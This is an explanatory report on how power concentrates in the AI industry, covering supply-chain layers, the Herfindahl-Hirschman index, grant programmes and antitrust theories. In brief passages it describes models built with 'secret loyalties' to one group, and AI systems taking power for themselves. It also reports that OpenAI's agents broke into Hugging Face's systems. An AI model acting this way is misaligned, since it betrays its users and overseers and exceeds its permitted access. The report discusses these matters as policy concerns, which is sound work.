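# Reducing the concentration of power in the AI industry: what funders and researchers propose, and how to tell whether it works

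## What concentration of power means in the AI industry

Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations can decide matters that affect many, while everyone else has only weak means to refuse, remove or replace them. In the AI industry the phrase "concentration of power" covers more than one worry, and a rule that helps with one may do nothing for another. Competition authorities look at the few companies that sell the chips, computing and models on which other businesses depend. Researchers concerned with the long run look at extreme power concentration, in which a small group gains durable control over the lives of nearly everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing careers, ranks that danger among the most pressing problems in the world, but also says that commercial competition might keep strong models in many hands.

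### The supply chain and what each layer controls

The AI supply chain runs from chips and data centres through cloud services and models to the applications and agents that people use. It also depends on data and skilled staff. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat it as a network of organisations, in which one firm is upstream of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work. They used a language model to extract these links from more than 13,000 public documents and mapped about 9,700 organisations. When they checked 50 links by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, one listed a completed deal as proposed, and four had sources they could not check. The map omits private deals, and it is densest around large model developers because the search began with 36 of them.

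The AI supply chain starts with chips. Nvidia, AMD and a few others design the processors that train and run AI models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC needs printing machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. A firm that controls any of these steps can choose which customers get scarce chips, how soon and at what price. Nvidia also keeps customers through CUDA, the programming software it bundles with its chips. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, lists the cost of switching away from CUDA among the reasons rivals struggle. Governments can also affect who gets chips by granting or withholding export licences. For example, Cen and colleagues record a plan by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia got permission to sell its H200 processor in China.

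Many companies rent compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model, from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Fees for moving data out, and software that works on only one cloud, make it expensive to leave. The provider can then raise prices, favour its own models over a customer's, or attach conditions when it invests in a model developer. Such conditions do not always last. Gambacorta and Shreeti wrote that OpenAI had to rely exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, but the records of Cen and colleagues, which run to October 2026, show OpenAI also serving its models through Google Cloud. Access to electricity is another barrier. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the typical wait for a new American power plant to join the grid at about five years, so rivals cannot quickly match a company that already has data centre sites with power.

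Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest existing capability, mostly sell access over the internet without giving customers the model itself. This lets them set prices and rules of use, cut a customer off, or launch a product that competes with the customer's own. *Compute and Antitrust*, a paper on the hardware supply chain, describes them as possible gatekeepers for the thousands of applications that depend on their models. Their control can also be indirect. According to one record in the supply-chain map, ByteDance used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, which gave OpenAI and Microsoft some control over what ByteDance could build. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, gives up most of this control because it cannot recall the copies.

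Distribution, the layer most people see, includes chatbots, search engines, office software and phones, and increasingly agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of tasks for a user. The owner of such a channel can make its own model the default or put its own services ahead of other firms'. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing, and Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) lists it as a risk when firms that build models or cloud infrastructure also run applications. Agents may give their makers more influence than search engines do. A search engine lists hotels for a person to choose from, but an agent may book one itself, so its maker can affect which hotel gets the business.

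Data gives companies leverage in two ways. Those with large consumer services can train on material that outsiders cannot get. Gambacorta and Shreeti give Gmail, Facebook and LinkedIn as examples, but caution that extra data may bring diminishing returns in some uses. Firms that prepare and label data can also gain leverage over the AI developers they supply. Scale AI has done this work for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Meta is now one of its investors. An AI developer with a stake in such a supplier could learn what its rivals were training on or delay their orders.

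Few people know how to train a frontier model, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. A large company can hire a start-up's whole team without buying the start-up, in a deal known as an acquihire. Such a deal may affect competition much as a merger does, yet the companies may not have to notify the authorities. *US M&A activity*, a review by the law firm McDermott, says recent requests for comment suggest that US agencies may write new rules for these deals. Skilled staff can also check their employers' power by refusing orders, resigning or speaking out.

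Some companies operate in most of these layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models, and owns a search engine and phone software through which people use those models. Better computing and more data help such a firm build better models, and the use of those models produces more data. The firm can also engage in foreclosure, which means denying rivals access on fair terms to an input or sales channel it controls.

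### Five kinds of concentration

There is no agreed way to classify concentrations of power. Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* distinguishes control of resources, information and political authority. Asking who holds the power and over whom is more useful for comparing remedies, and it gives five kinds that people often treat as one.

Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices higher or quality lower than competition would allow, or to exclude rivals. It is the main target of competition law.

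Political influence is the ability to shape laws, appointments and public opinion. It often grows out of market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a dominant firm has both money to spend on politics and profits worth defending there, and that the influence it buys helps it stay dominant. It can be hard to tell why a company makes a particular request. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September 2026 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree on limits to development.

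Access to the strongest models is exclusive when only a few people can use them. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. Whoever holds such a model could gain from it without selling anything, by using it for research, trading or hacking, and no customer would notice a change in price.

Control inside an organisation depends on who can give orders and who can stop them. A company with thousands of employees and shareholders may still leave its most important decisions to one founder with special voting rights. AI could concentrate control further. Large undertakings have generally needed the cooperation of many workers; the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours expects that need to shrink as AI systems replace employees.

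A state or a single country can control a layer of the industry even where firms compete hard. A government may command the companies on its territory, or a country may be home to most of the layer. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Gallium makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, so Akimitsu sees the danger as losing the supply altogether. If an input accounts for a thousandth of a product's cost, doubling its price adds about a tenth of one per cent to that cost, but a manufacturer that cannot get the input cannot make the product.

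A company can have one of these kinds of power without the others. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, sells an ordinary chatbot and has 4 per cent of the market, as does each of its 24 competitors. It cannot raise its price without losing customers, and it has no political influence. But it also has a secret model far stronger than any rival's, which nine people use to trade shares and find flaws in other companies' software. Larkfield therefore has almost no market power but has exclusive access to a very strong model. If its founder alone decides what the model does, control inside the company is concentrated too. A board with the right to inspect the model's use and dismiss the founder would change that without affecting Larkfield's market share. Larkfield might gain political influence later if the founder spent the trading profits on election campaigns. If the government seized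 the model, control would pass to the state, but the chatbot market would stay the same.

Now suppose that Larkfield offers the model to any paying customer. This spreads access to the model beyond Larkfield, but it also concentrates the market, because customers leave the other firms and Larkfield soon has a 60 per cent share.

### Measuring a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the HHI is 3,000, and it rises to 3,400 if the two smallest merge.

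| Firm | Share before | Squared | Share after | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,600 | 40 | 1,600 |
| B | 30 | 900 | 30 | 900 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 30 (C and D together) | 900 |
| D | 10 | 100 | – | – |
| HHI | | 3,000 | | 3,400 |

The merger adds 400 points. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², which equals 2*ab*, here 2 × 20 × 10. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so firm A, with 40 per cent of the market, contributes more than half of the original score. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 before the merger and 2.9 after it.

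The current US thresholds come from guidelines that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in December 2023. Under *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. They also presume it illegal if the merged firm would have more than 30 per cent of the market and the index would rise by more than 100 points. The example easily meets the first test but just misses the second, because the merged firm has exactly 30 per cent. For comparison, a market of five equal firms scores 2,000 and a market of six scores 1,667.

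The 2010 guidelines were more lenient, with thresholds of 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). After the change of administration in 2025, it was unclear whether the stricter 2023 version would survive. *Use of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Assefi, 2025), a memo from the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, kept it in place, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same. In July 2026, a handbook for lawyers, Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), still described the 2023 guidelines as shaping merger review. The guidelines are not law, so courts need not follow them, and merging firms can rebut the presumption with evidence.

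The index depends heavily on how one defines the market. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder, 2024) gives the example of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who told Congress in 2020 that his company accounted for less than 1 per cent of a $25 trillion global retail market. Amazon's share of online shopping in the United States would be far larger. The index depends just as much on what one counts. For frontier models, Akimitsu gets an index near 1,150 from usage on one routing platform, about 490 from the number of models each developer produced, and over 5,500 from a provisional count by country. The country figure is higher partly because combining firms by country can never lower the sum of squared shares.

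Concentration scores based on market shares also leave out ties of ownership and finance. If a cloud company owns a large stake in a model developer and also sells its own models, a simple calculation treats the two as independent rivals. Cen and colleagues draw attention to circular financing, in which company A invests in B, B in C, and C in A. Market shares would not reveal this either. A high score also doesn't show whether a firm won its share by making a better product or by shutting others out. Economists can tell only by studying the market in question.

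The HHI's largest omission is an advantage that a firm keeps secret, as Larkfield shows. While Larkfield keeps its model secret, its market's HHI is 25 × 4², or 400, which any competition authority would regard as healthy. After it releases the model and takes 60 per cent of the market, with the other 24 firms splitting the rest equally, the HHI rises ninefold to about 3,670, just as the secret advantage disappears. The HHI is a reasonable first check for market power but a poor guide to the other four kinds of concentration.

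### The language of grantmaking

Much of the work on these problems depends on grants from foundations and governments. A request for proposals is a public call in which a funder states what it wants to pay for and how it will choose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, issued one on AI and power concentration. The institute listed suitable topics, promised review by outside experts, and described projects it would probably turn down, including those that equated "democratization" with making AI capabilities widely available. Applicants had to submit a budget, a project description and a statement of at most 200 words on the project's expected impact.

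Any such statement rests on a theory of change, the stated chain of steps by which a project is supposed to lead to the result its funder wants. For example, a group might ask for $300,000 to make it easier for companies to switch between cloud providers. It would hire a lawyer and two engineers to write a standard contract and software for moving data. The group expects public agencies to adopt the contract and cloud providers to cut their exit fees to win public business, which would let smaller AI developers bargain for better terms. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The group may write an excellent contract that no agency adopts, or the fees may fall but customers may stay with their providers for other reasons. Writing down the steps helps the funder see what to check and when.

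Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant or policy and what would have happened without it. If the exit fees fall but a regulator was about to ban them anyway, the grant achieved little, except perhaps making them fall sooner. If another foundation would have paid for the same project six months later, the first funder's impact is the six months gained, plus whatever the second foundation did with the money it saved. Nobody can observe the world in which the grant was never made, so any figure for counterfactual impact is an estimate whose accuracy depends on the comparison used to produce it.

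## Who pays for this work and what they fund

Few funders treat the concentration of power through AI as a separate problem, and the grants they have announced for it total a few million dollars. Far more money goes to related causes, such as preventing AI catastrophes or giving communities a say over AI in schools and workplaces. Some of that money supports work on concentration without describing it that way. The AI industry is becoming a major source of charitable money, so future critics of the largest AI companies may depend on donors who own shares in them.

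### Grants for work on concentration

The Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million in its 2024 call and expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000 over at most three years. Only universities, civil society groups and other non-profits could apply. The institute described the danger broadly, including monopolies, governments that use AI for surveillance, and AI systems that take power for themselves. Outside experts reviewed the applications, and a panel then ranked them.

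The institute made 13 awards. The amounts below come from its pages on six of them: *OpenMined Foundation* (2025), *CalMatters* (2025), *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), *Institute for Security and Technology*, *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025) and *Formation Research* (2025).

| Recipient | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMined | Software that lets data owners control and charge for AI companies' use of their content | $1,661,750 |
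| CalMatters and The Markup | Investigations, and tools to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign donations | $350,000 |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Articles on AI developers' influence in politics, information and the military | $315,975 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Guidance on when antitrust agencies should weigh national security in AI cases | $242,981 |
| Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative | An index of how far AI helps governments concentrate power | $157,565 |
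| Formation Research | Forecasts of how power structures could become permanent, and ways to prevent it | $80,300 |
| Total for the six | | $2,808,571 |

OpenMined received 59 per cent of this money, which was more than three times what the institute had expected to pay for any one project. Many publishers now sue AI companies or block them from collecting their material. Under OpenMined's design, a publisher would keep its articles on its own machines and charge AI companies for each query it processes there. That would shift some leverage from AI developers to the owners of data, but only if developers agree to pay for queries when they can often get similar text free.

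Three of the other seven awards pay for different work. The Center for AI Safety is to run its own call for research on safeguards that survive when someone alters an open-weight model. Mila, a Canadian research institute, is to simulate social media discussions and test defences against AI-powered manipulation. A third project reviews laws on mass surveillance. The funder probably exceeded its $4 million ceiling. It would have done so if the seven awards averaged more than about $170,000 each, and most of its planned range of award sizes is above that figure.

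The awards only partly match the topics in the call. The institute listed public AI first, meaning models, computing or data under public control and for public purposes, and also included new ways to redistribute income. None of the nine projects described here would build a public model or study redistribution. Four of them investigate, measure or forecast concentration, which makes sense for a young field but leaves reducing it to others. Outside the call, Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* includes support for "Unmasking AI", which examines, among other things, the relationship between large technology companies and governments.

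Longview Philanthropy, a non-profit grantmaker, offered more money per project and defined the problem more narrowly. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, covers only the extreme case. Longview describes three ways it could come about. AI could replace the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation rulers have always needed. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Or someone could build a model that serves one person or group ahead of the law and every other allegiance, which is called a secret loyalty if the model's other users don't know about it. Longview admits that it lacks detailed forecasts, but thinks hard-to-reverse steps could plausibly occur within five years.

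It named twelve priority areas, in no order of importance:

- foundational research
- monitoring of developments that companies or governments may keep secret
- the integrity of AI systems, including the detection of secret loyalties
- frontier companies' own policies
- law-following AI, meaning systems that refuse unlawful orders even from their operator
- oversight of AI in government and national security
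- misuse of autonomous weapons
- protection against mass surveillance
- political economy, including taxation, redistribution and alternatives to nationalising AI
- AI tools that inform citizens and help them deliberate
- computing capacity in democracies
- training, events and other field-building

Two of these areas could themselves concentrate power, and Longview recognises this risk in one of them. An independent registry of model fingerprints could show whether someone had tampered with a model, but a government could also use such controls to decide who may train one, so Longview required applicants to consider that misuse. Longview also wants computing capacity to be spread across allied democracies and those democracies to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. This would make control by a single country less likely but leave a group of countries with a large lead over the rest.

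Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, initially for 6 to 18 months. A separate career-funding track supports individuals, usually for about three months, while they learn the field or move into it. It can pay for a stipend, a post-doctoral position or a professor's release from teaching. Longview had in mind people from varied backgrounds, including economists, investigative journalists and former intelligence officers. Companies could also apply for project grants, but they must publish the results free of charge before using them commercially, and may have to repay the whole grant if they don't. Longview does not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026.

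Forethought, a research organisation with offices in Oxford, works on a similar problem less formally. Its *Expression of interest (power concentration)* was open until 1 February 2026 to people who wanted to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration or of coups carried out with AI. Applicants did not need a project, or even an idea for one. Forethought offered consulting contracts, seed money, introductions to funders and help with administration, but named no budget. Its list of useful expertise included antitrust, national security, information security and the decline of democracies.

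Competition in the AI market gets the smallest grants. European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows* names eight teams, chosen from 201 applicants, with grants between $40,480 and $70,000. The total is about $479,000, which the Open Society Foundations provided. Several of the topics are ones a competition authority might investigate:

- Nicolas Eschenbaum set out to estimate foundation models' market shares from public software repositories.
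- David Gray Widder planned to track cloud companies' investments in AI start-ups.
- Margarida Silva proposed to follow the money through the supply chain of start-ups that make generative AI.
- Friso Bostoen and Giorgio Monti took on the market for training data, in which large publishers get deals and small creators mostly do not.
- Isha Suri, Shyam Krishnakumar and Titiksha Vashist asked whether open cloud computing could work in India.

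The other three teams chose to study military contracts, AI for genetic engineering, and automated trading in Europe's energy market. The last has little to do with AI companies' power. Only 4 per cent of the 201 applicants succeeded. Funding every applicant at the average award of about $60,000 would have cost about $12 million. Many of the rejected proposals may not have deserved a grant, but the field does not seem to be small for lack of willing researchers.

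### Money from neighbouring causes

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds AI governance work to prevent global catastrophes. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 25 January 2026, covered technical governance, government policy, company policy, international agreements, law and strategic analysis, and listed antitrust under law. An antitrust project would still have needed major relevance to a catastrophe, such as the misuse or loss of control of a very capable system, so a project concerned only with higher prices for cloud customers would not have qualified.

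Funders can support work on concentration without labelling it that way. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Coefficient's money. That is more than six times the Future of Life Institute's award. The grant supports software and secure hardware that could let outside evaluators test a frontier model without the company handing it over. This could give outsiders a check on a company with exclusive access to a very strong model, but Open Philanthropy filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, so a total of only the grants labelled "power concentration" would leave it out.

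Counting every grant that sounds relevant would overstate the funding for this work. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, founded Humanity AI with a plan to spend $500 million over five years. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first grants, announced in May 2026. Ten organisations received $500,000 each. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how communities can direct AI. The other $10 million was for an open call.

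How much of this bears on concentration depends on the test:

- None of the stated purposes mentions competition, market power or the ownership of AI, so on a strict reading the answer is nothing.
- A more reasonable count would include the AI Now Institute, a research group long critical of large technology companies, and TechEquity, which seeks to hold the industry accountable for its economic effects. Together they received $1 million, or one-eighth of the $8 million awarded.
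- If any grant counts that gives the public more means to refuse or change what AI companies do, AI Civics and the Distributed AI Research Institute belong as well, and the figure rises to $4.5 million.

The middle figure is the fairest comparison with the other programmes. The broadest figure depends on public discussion leading to real control over companies, and a library meeting falls far short of giving the public that control.

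Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* will probably do little to change how this work is funded. It offers $75,000 to $1 million for projects led by affected communities in one of three areas: education, labour and the economy, or the arts and humanities. Among projects that rely on AI models, it gives priority to those that use open ones, and it favours technical work that moves away from companies' proprietary models. A union could use a grant to fight workplace surveillance, but an economist could not apply for one just to study market concentration, because Humanity AI excludes projects that are mainly research.

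The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gives more in a single round than most of these programmes. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American non-profits, an average of about $307,000 each. The priorities are community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. The fund does not aim to reduce the concentration of power in AI, although its grants are unrestricted, so some of the journalists may investigate AI companies.

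### How the calls differ

| Funder | Main concern | Size of grant | What it declines | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | AI that concentrates wealth, information and political authority | $100,000–$500,000 expected | Repeats of existing anti-concentration methods; wider access treated as democracy; transfers of power to AI systems | Relevance and expected impact |
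| Longview Philanthropy | Durable control by a small group | $100,000–$2 million a year | AI safety, existing inequality and technology policy at large; partisan or election work | Theory of change, track record, judgement, risks, cost-effectiveness |
| Forethought | Extreme power concentration and AI-enabled coups | No set amount | No stated exclusions | Expertise, initiative, willingness to consider very advanced AI |
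| European AI & Society Fund | Market power in AI | Up to $70,000 | No stated exclusions | Competition among 201 applicants |
| Coefficient Giving | Global catastrophe | $200,000–$2 million a year | Work without major relevance to catastrophe | Longview's five criteria, plus scale |
| Humanity AI, open call | Communities' lack of a say over AI | $75,000–$1 million | Research alone, AI literacy, promotion of AI tools | Community leadership; priority for open models |
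| OpenAI Foundation | Local non-profits' use and understanding of AI | About $307,000 on average | No stated exclusions | Fit with three community priorities |

The group described earlier wants $300,000 to make it easier for companies to switch between cloud providers. Its plan might well help smaller AI developers. But the Future of Life Institute wanted methods that deal with problems specific to AI, and would probably see the plan as an existing competition remedy applied to a new market. Longview would probably see it as general technology policy, unless the group could show how exit fees help a small clique gain lasting control. Coefficient would look for a link to catastrophe, and Humanity AI for leadership by an affected community. The European fund's fellowships fit the subject best, but they pay for investigation and would cover less than a quarter of the budget.

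A good argument for the exclusions is that a grant may make more difference in a neglected field. Competition authorities already employ lawyers and economists to work on mergers and monopolies, whereas very few people study secret loyalties or how to keep automated armies under lawful control. The Future of Life Institute also gave evidence for its doubts about familiar remedies, pointing out that technology companies had become very powerful even though open-source alternatives existed for most of their core products. But it did not rule out antitrust altogether, and its grant to the Institute for Security and Technology funds work on a question AI has made more pressing: what an agency should do when a company says that breaking it up would weaken the country.

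The argument's weakness is that a public agency's budget does not pay for outsiders who bring it evidence, challenge its decisions or press it to act. That work depends on general-purpose foundations. Ford, for example, approved $367,500 for AI Now in November 2025, listed as *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*. The research is about the harms of concentrated, unchecked power in technology companies, which is closer to the subject than anything in Humanity AI's first round. But Ford is also a founder of Humanity AI, so AI Now's grants from the two are less independent than they look, and a change of priorities at Ford could affect both.

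The funders also disagree about openness. Humanity AI prioritizes open models, apparently because it believes communities can shape and control models they can inspect and alter. The Future of Life Institute thinks openness helps make some companies less dependent on others but isn't enough to give the public power, and it worries that users can remove a model's safeguards. The two could fund the same open model for different reasons, though the institute would want to see the safeguards first.

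Longview's and Coefficient's lists of criteria share five headings and much of their wording, so applicants can reuse most of a proposal. But a good idea that fails to impress one funder may fail with the other for the same reason, so applicants may have fewer independent chances than there are funders.

### How large the sums are

The six Future of Life Institute awards in the table, the eight European fellowships and Ford's grant to AI Now come to about $3.7 million. They cover different periods, so this is not an annual budget. A safer estimate is that identifiable spending on the subject has been in the single-digit millions of dollars. Two Longview grants at the top of its typical range would exceed the $3.7 million in a single year, and its first round will probably determine whether spending reaches the tens of millions.

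These grants are hard to compare with company lobbying because American companies report federal lobbying separately from state lobbying, and their campaign donations, advertising and support for friendly research appear in other records or in none. The CalMatters project should help, because it extends an existing database to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign money. Even with good totals, a dollar of grants would not offset a dollar of lobbying. American private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, so most of this money buys studies, journalism and software, while a company can pay someone to argue for a particular clause in a bill.

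Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a charitable fund, which would be worth $75 billion at that price. If the fund spent one-twentieth of its value each year, it would pay out $3.75 billion, about a thousand times the $3.7 million identified above.

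### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Some of the people best placed to pay for limits on AI companies' power own those companies. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a fund that will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic and may give to non-profits or directly to groups of people. Subject to stockholders' approval, the fund starts with 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic's board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. No equity in the fund may go to lobbying or political giving, but Anthropic can still lobby with its other money. The rule also leaves open whether a fund that Anthropic owns, and that grows when Anthropic grows, would pay for work meant to make Anthropic less powerful.

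Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation owns a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. In principle this lets a charity restrain a frontier developer, but the foundation's wealth depends on that developer's success. Recipients of its community grants may use any company's AI tools or none, which avoids one conflict of interest. A stronger test of the foundation's independence would be whether it makes a large, unrestricted grant to an organisation that wants to break up OpenAI or limit what it may build.

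Individual shareholders may matter more than either fund. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees also hold shares, most of which they cannot sell or donate until spring 2027. These donors may disagree with one another or with Anthropic, and some may well want to fund the company's critics. Olson reports close ties between Anthropic's founders and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. Critics around the Trump administration have attacked the movement's moral priorities, such as its interest in animal welfare, and that objection would apply even if the donors owned no AI shares.

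Other critics object to the financial ties themselves. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Her example is Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. A fall in AI share prices could then cut watchdogs' budgets just when companies under financial pressure were taking more risks.

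Bass (2026), a critic writing on the social network X, goes much further. He alleges that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, and that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and other groups in the same funding network therefore cannot judge Anthropic independently. His figures are unconfirmed. Even if they are right, a shareholding gives the donor a motive to favour Anthropic but does not show that any evaluator changed a finding. The motive would not always favour leniency, since a donor with Anthropic shares might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI. Funders could clear up the uncertainty about their holdings in AI companies by publishing them alongside their grants.

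Ties of this kind are older than the current boom. Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that the Future of Life Institute had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Musk helped found OpenAI later that year and later started a rival, xAI. Traditional foundations may have a milder version of the same problem, because any endowment invested across the American stock market includes shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. Those shares would usually be a much smaller part of the endowment than Anthropic shares are of an Anthropic founder's wealth.

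The Future of Life Institute, Longview and Coefficient all ask whether a project is likely to work, but none of them lists financial independence from AI companies in its published selection criteria. The omission may be harmless for a study of autonomous weapons. It matters more for a project that audits a frontier developer or recommends breaking one up, because the audience will want to know who paid.

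## Using competition law against dominant AI companies

Competition law lets governments block mergers and take dominant firms to court for shutting out rivals. Most of the funders described above leave this work to public agencies, but a loose group of campaigners, lawyers and former officials, often called anti-monopolists, see it as the first remedy to try.

### The anti-monopoly view

Anti-monopolists hold that private power threatens self-government as well as raising prices. They argue that a firm that controls one layer of the AI supply chain uses it to take over the next, and gains political power as it grows. They therefore want governments to step in early, while there are still rivals to protect. AI Now Institute (2024) and other groups told the European Commission that a few firms already dominated generative AI, and blamed decades of weak enforcement in digital markets.

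Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, finds the same pattern in earlier technological changes. When the web browser threatened to become more important than the operating system, Microsoft used several tactics to exclude the browser maker Netscape. When people moved to phones, Facebook struggled on mobile, so it bought Instagram, which was doing well there.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks companies can use openness as a step towards control. In *From open internet to open intelligence*, published by Brookings, he recalls that today's large platforms campaigned for open broadband networks when they needed those networks to reach customers. He warns that the same companies may share AI freely until others depend on it and then close it off.

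The view has supporters in both American parties. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Trump, worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products, for example through lower prices, earlier access to compute or bundling (Bologa 2026, *AI Antitrust*).

AI agents are the clearest example of how market power can become political power. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, sets out the thinking of the Open Markets Institute, a leading anti-monopoly group. If one company's agent handles most people's shopping, news and dealings with government, that company can influence what they buy and what they learn about politics. It could also cut them off from services they need.

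Microsoft's history only partly supports the anti-monopolists' case. The company beat Netscape but later did badly in phones and search, so power in one layer does not always carry over to the next. Anti-monopolists can reply that the US government's case against Microsoft made the company more cautious and left room for Google, which also fits these events.

### How a dominant firm can shut out rivals

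Being large is not illegal, so an authority needs a theory of harm, which is an account of how a particular deal or practice would weaken competition.

Foreclosure requires both the ability to shut rivals out and a reason to do it. A chipmaker that also rents out computing can supply its own cloud first and leave rival clouds waiting. This is profitable only if the chipmaker gains more from customers who switch to its cloud than it loses on the chips it withholds. Scarcity makes this more likely, because a firm that can sell every chip elsewhere loses almost nothing by turning a customer away. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, raised this concern about Nvidia, whose chips were reportedly sold out for the next year. Bologa describes a similar worry about Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies and now competes with some of them in data centre chips. The FTC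 is reportedly investigating.

Tying means selling one product on condition that the customer also takes another. A discount can have nearly the same effect. Suppose data centres must buy a firm's processor for $100 and could buy networking equipment from a rival for $20. If the firm offers the processor with its own networking equipment for $105, the rival has to charge less than $5 to make a sale, even if its equipment is better. PYMNTS's *US Progressive Groups and Senator Warren Urge DOJ Probe* reports that ten advocacy groups complained in 2024 about Nvidia's bundling of software with hardware. Products designed together may work better, though. The economist Hazlett told a Senate committee that firms should be free to test such combinations, and gave Tesla's purchase of a solar-panel maker as an example.

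In a cloud-for-equity partnership, a cloud company invests in a model developer, which then spends much of the money on the investor's cloud. Suppose the cloud company pays $10 billion for a stake and gets $8 billion back in cloud sales that cost it $4 billion to provide. The stake has cost it a net $6 billion, while a pension fund would pay $10 billion for the same shares. The cloud company may also learn about the developer's plans and keep a large customer away from other clouds. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* draws on an FTC staff report of January 2025 to argue that such deals tie the most promising developers to companies they might otherwise have displaced. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud owners profit whichever developer wins, because every developer needs more computing.

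These partnerships can escape merger review in Europe because EU merger law applies only when a buyer gains decisive influence over a company. SOMO's *Prevent Big Tech's takeover of genAI* points out that this excludes many minority stakes. However, AI companies can become less dependent on their partners without regulators intervening, as OpenAI did with Microsoft's cloud.

A licence-and-hire deal is a kind of acquihire in which the buyer also licenses the target's technology. In the United States, a large share purchase requires a filing with the antitrust agencies and a waiting period, while a non-exclusive licence and job offers generally do not. The target can stay in business, but it loses the staff who made it a competitive threat. Nvidia made a $20 billion deal of this kind with Groq, another designer of AI chips. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal,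 Reuters reports*, says the Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal this way to avoid a merger review. The agencies can challenge a deal that needed no filing, but the staff have usually moved by the time they do.

### What market power in AI could do to workers and buyers

Athey and Scott Morton, economists who have both worked in the Justice Department's antitrust division, think market power in AI could hurt workers as well as customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), they model a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier. Only one of the country's two sectors can use AI. Firms that adopt it no longer need unskilled workers, who all move to the other sector and push down wages there.

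The supplier charges each firm an access fee and a fee for each unit of use. Raising the usage fee increases firms' costs and therefore prices, while raising the access fee drives some firms out of business, which leaves buyers with less variety. Neither fee brings back the lost jobs as long as AI remains cheaper than the old method. Displaced workers may therefore face both lower wages and, like other buyers, higher prices, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

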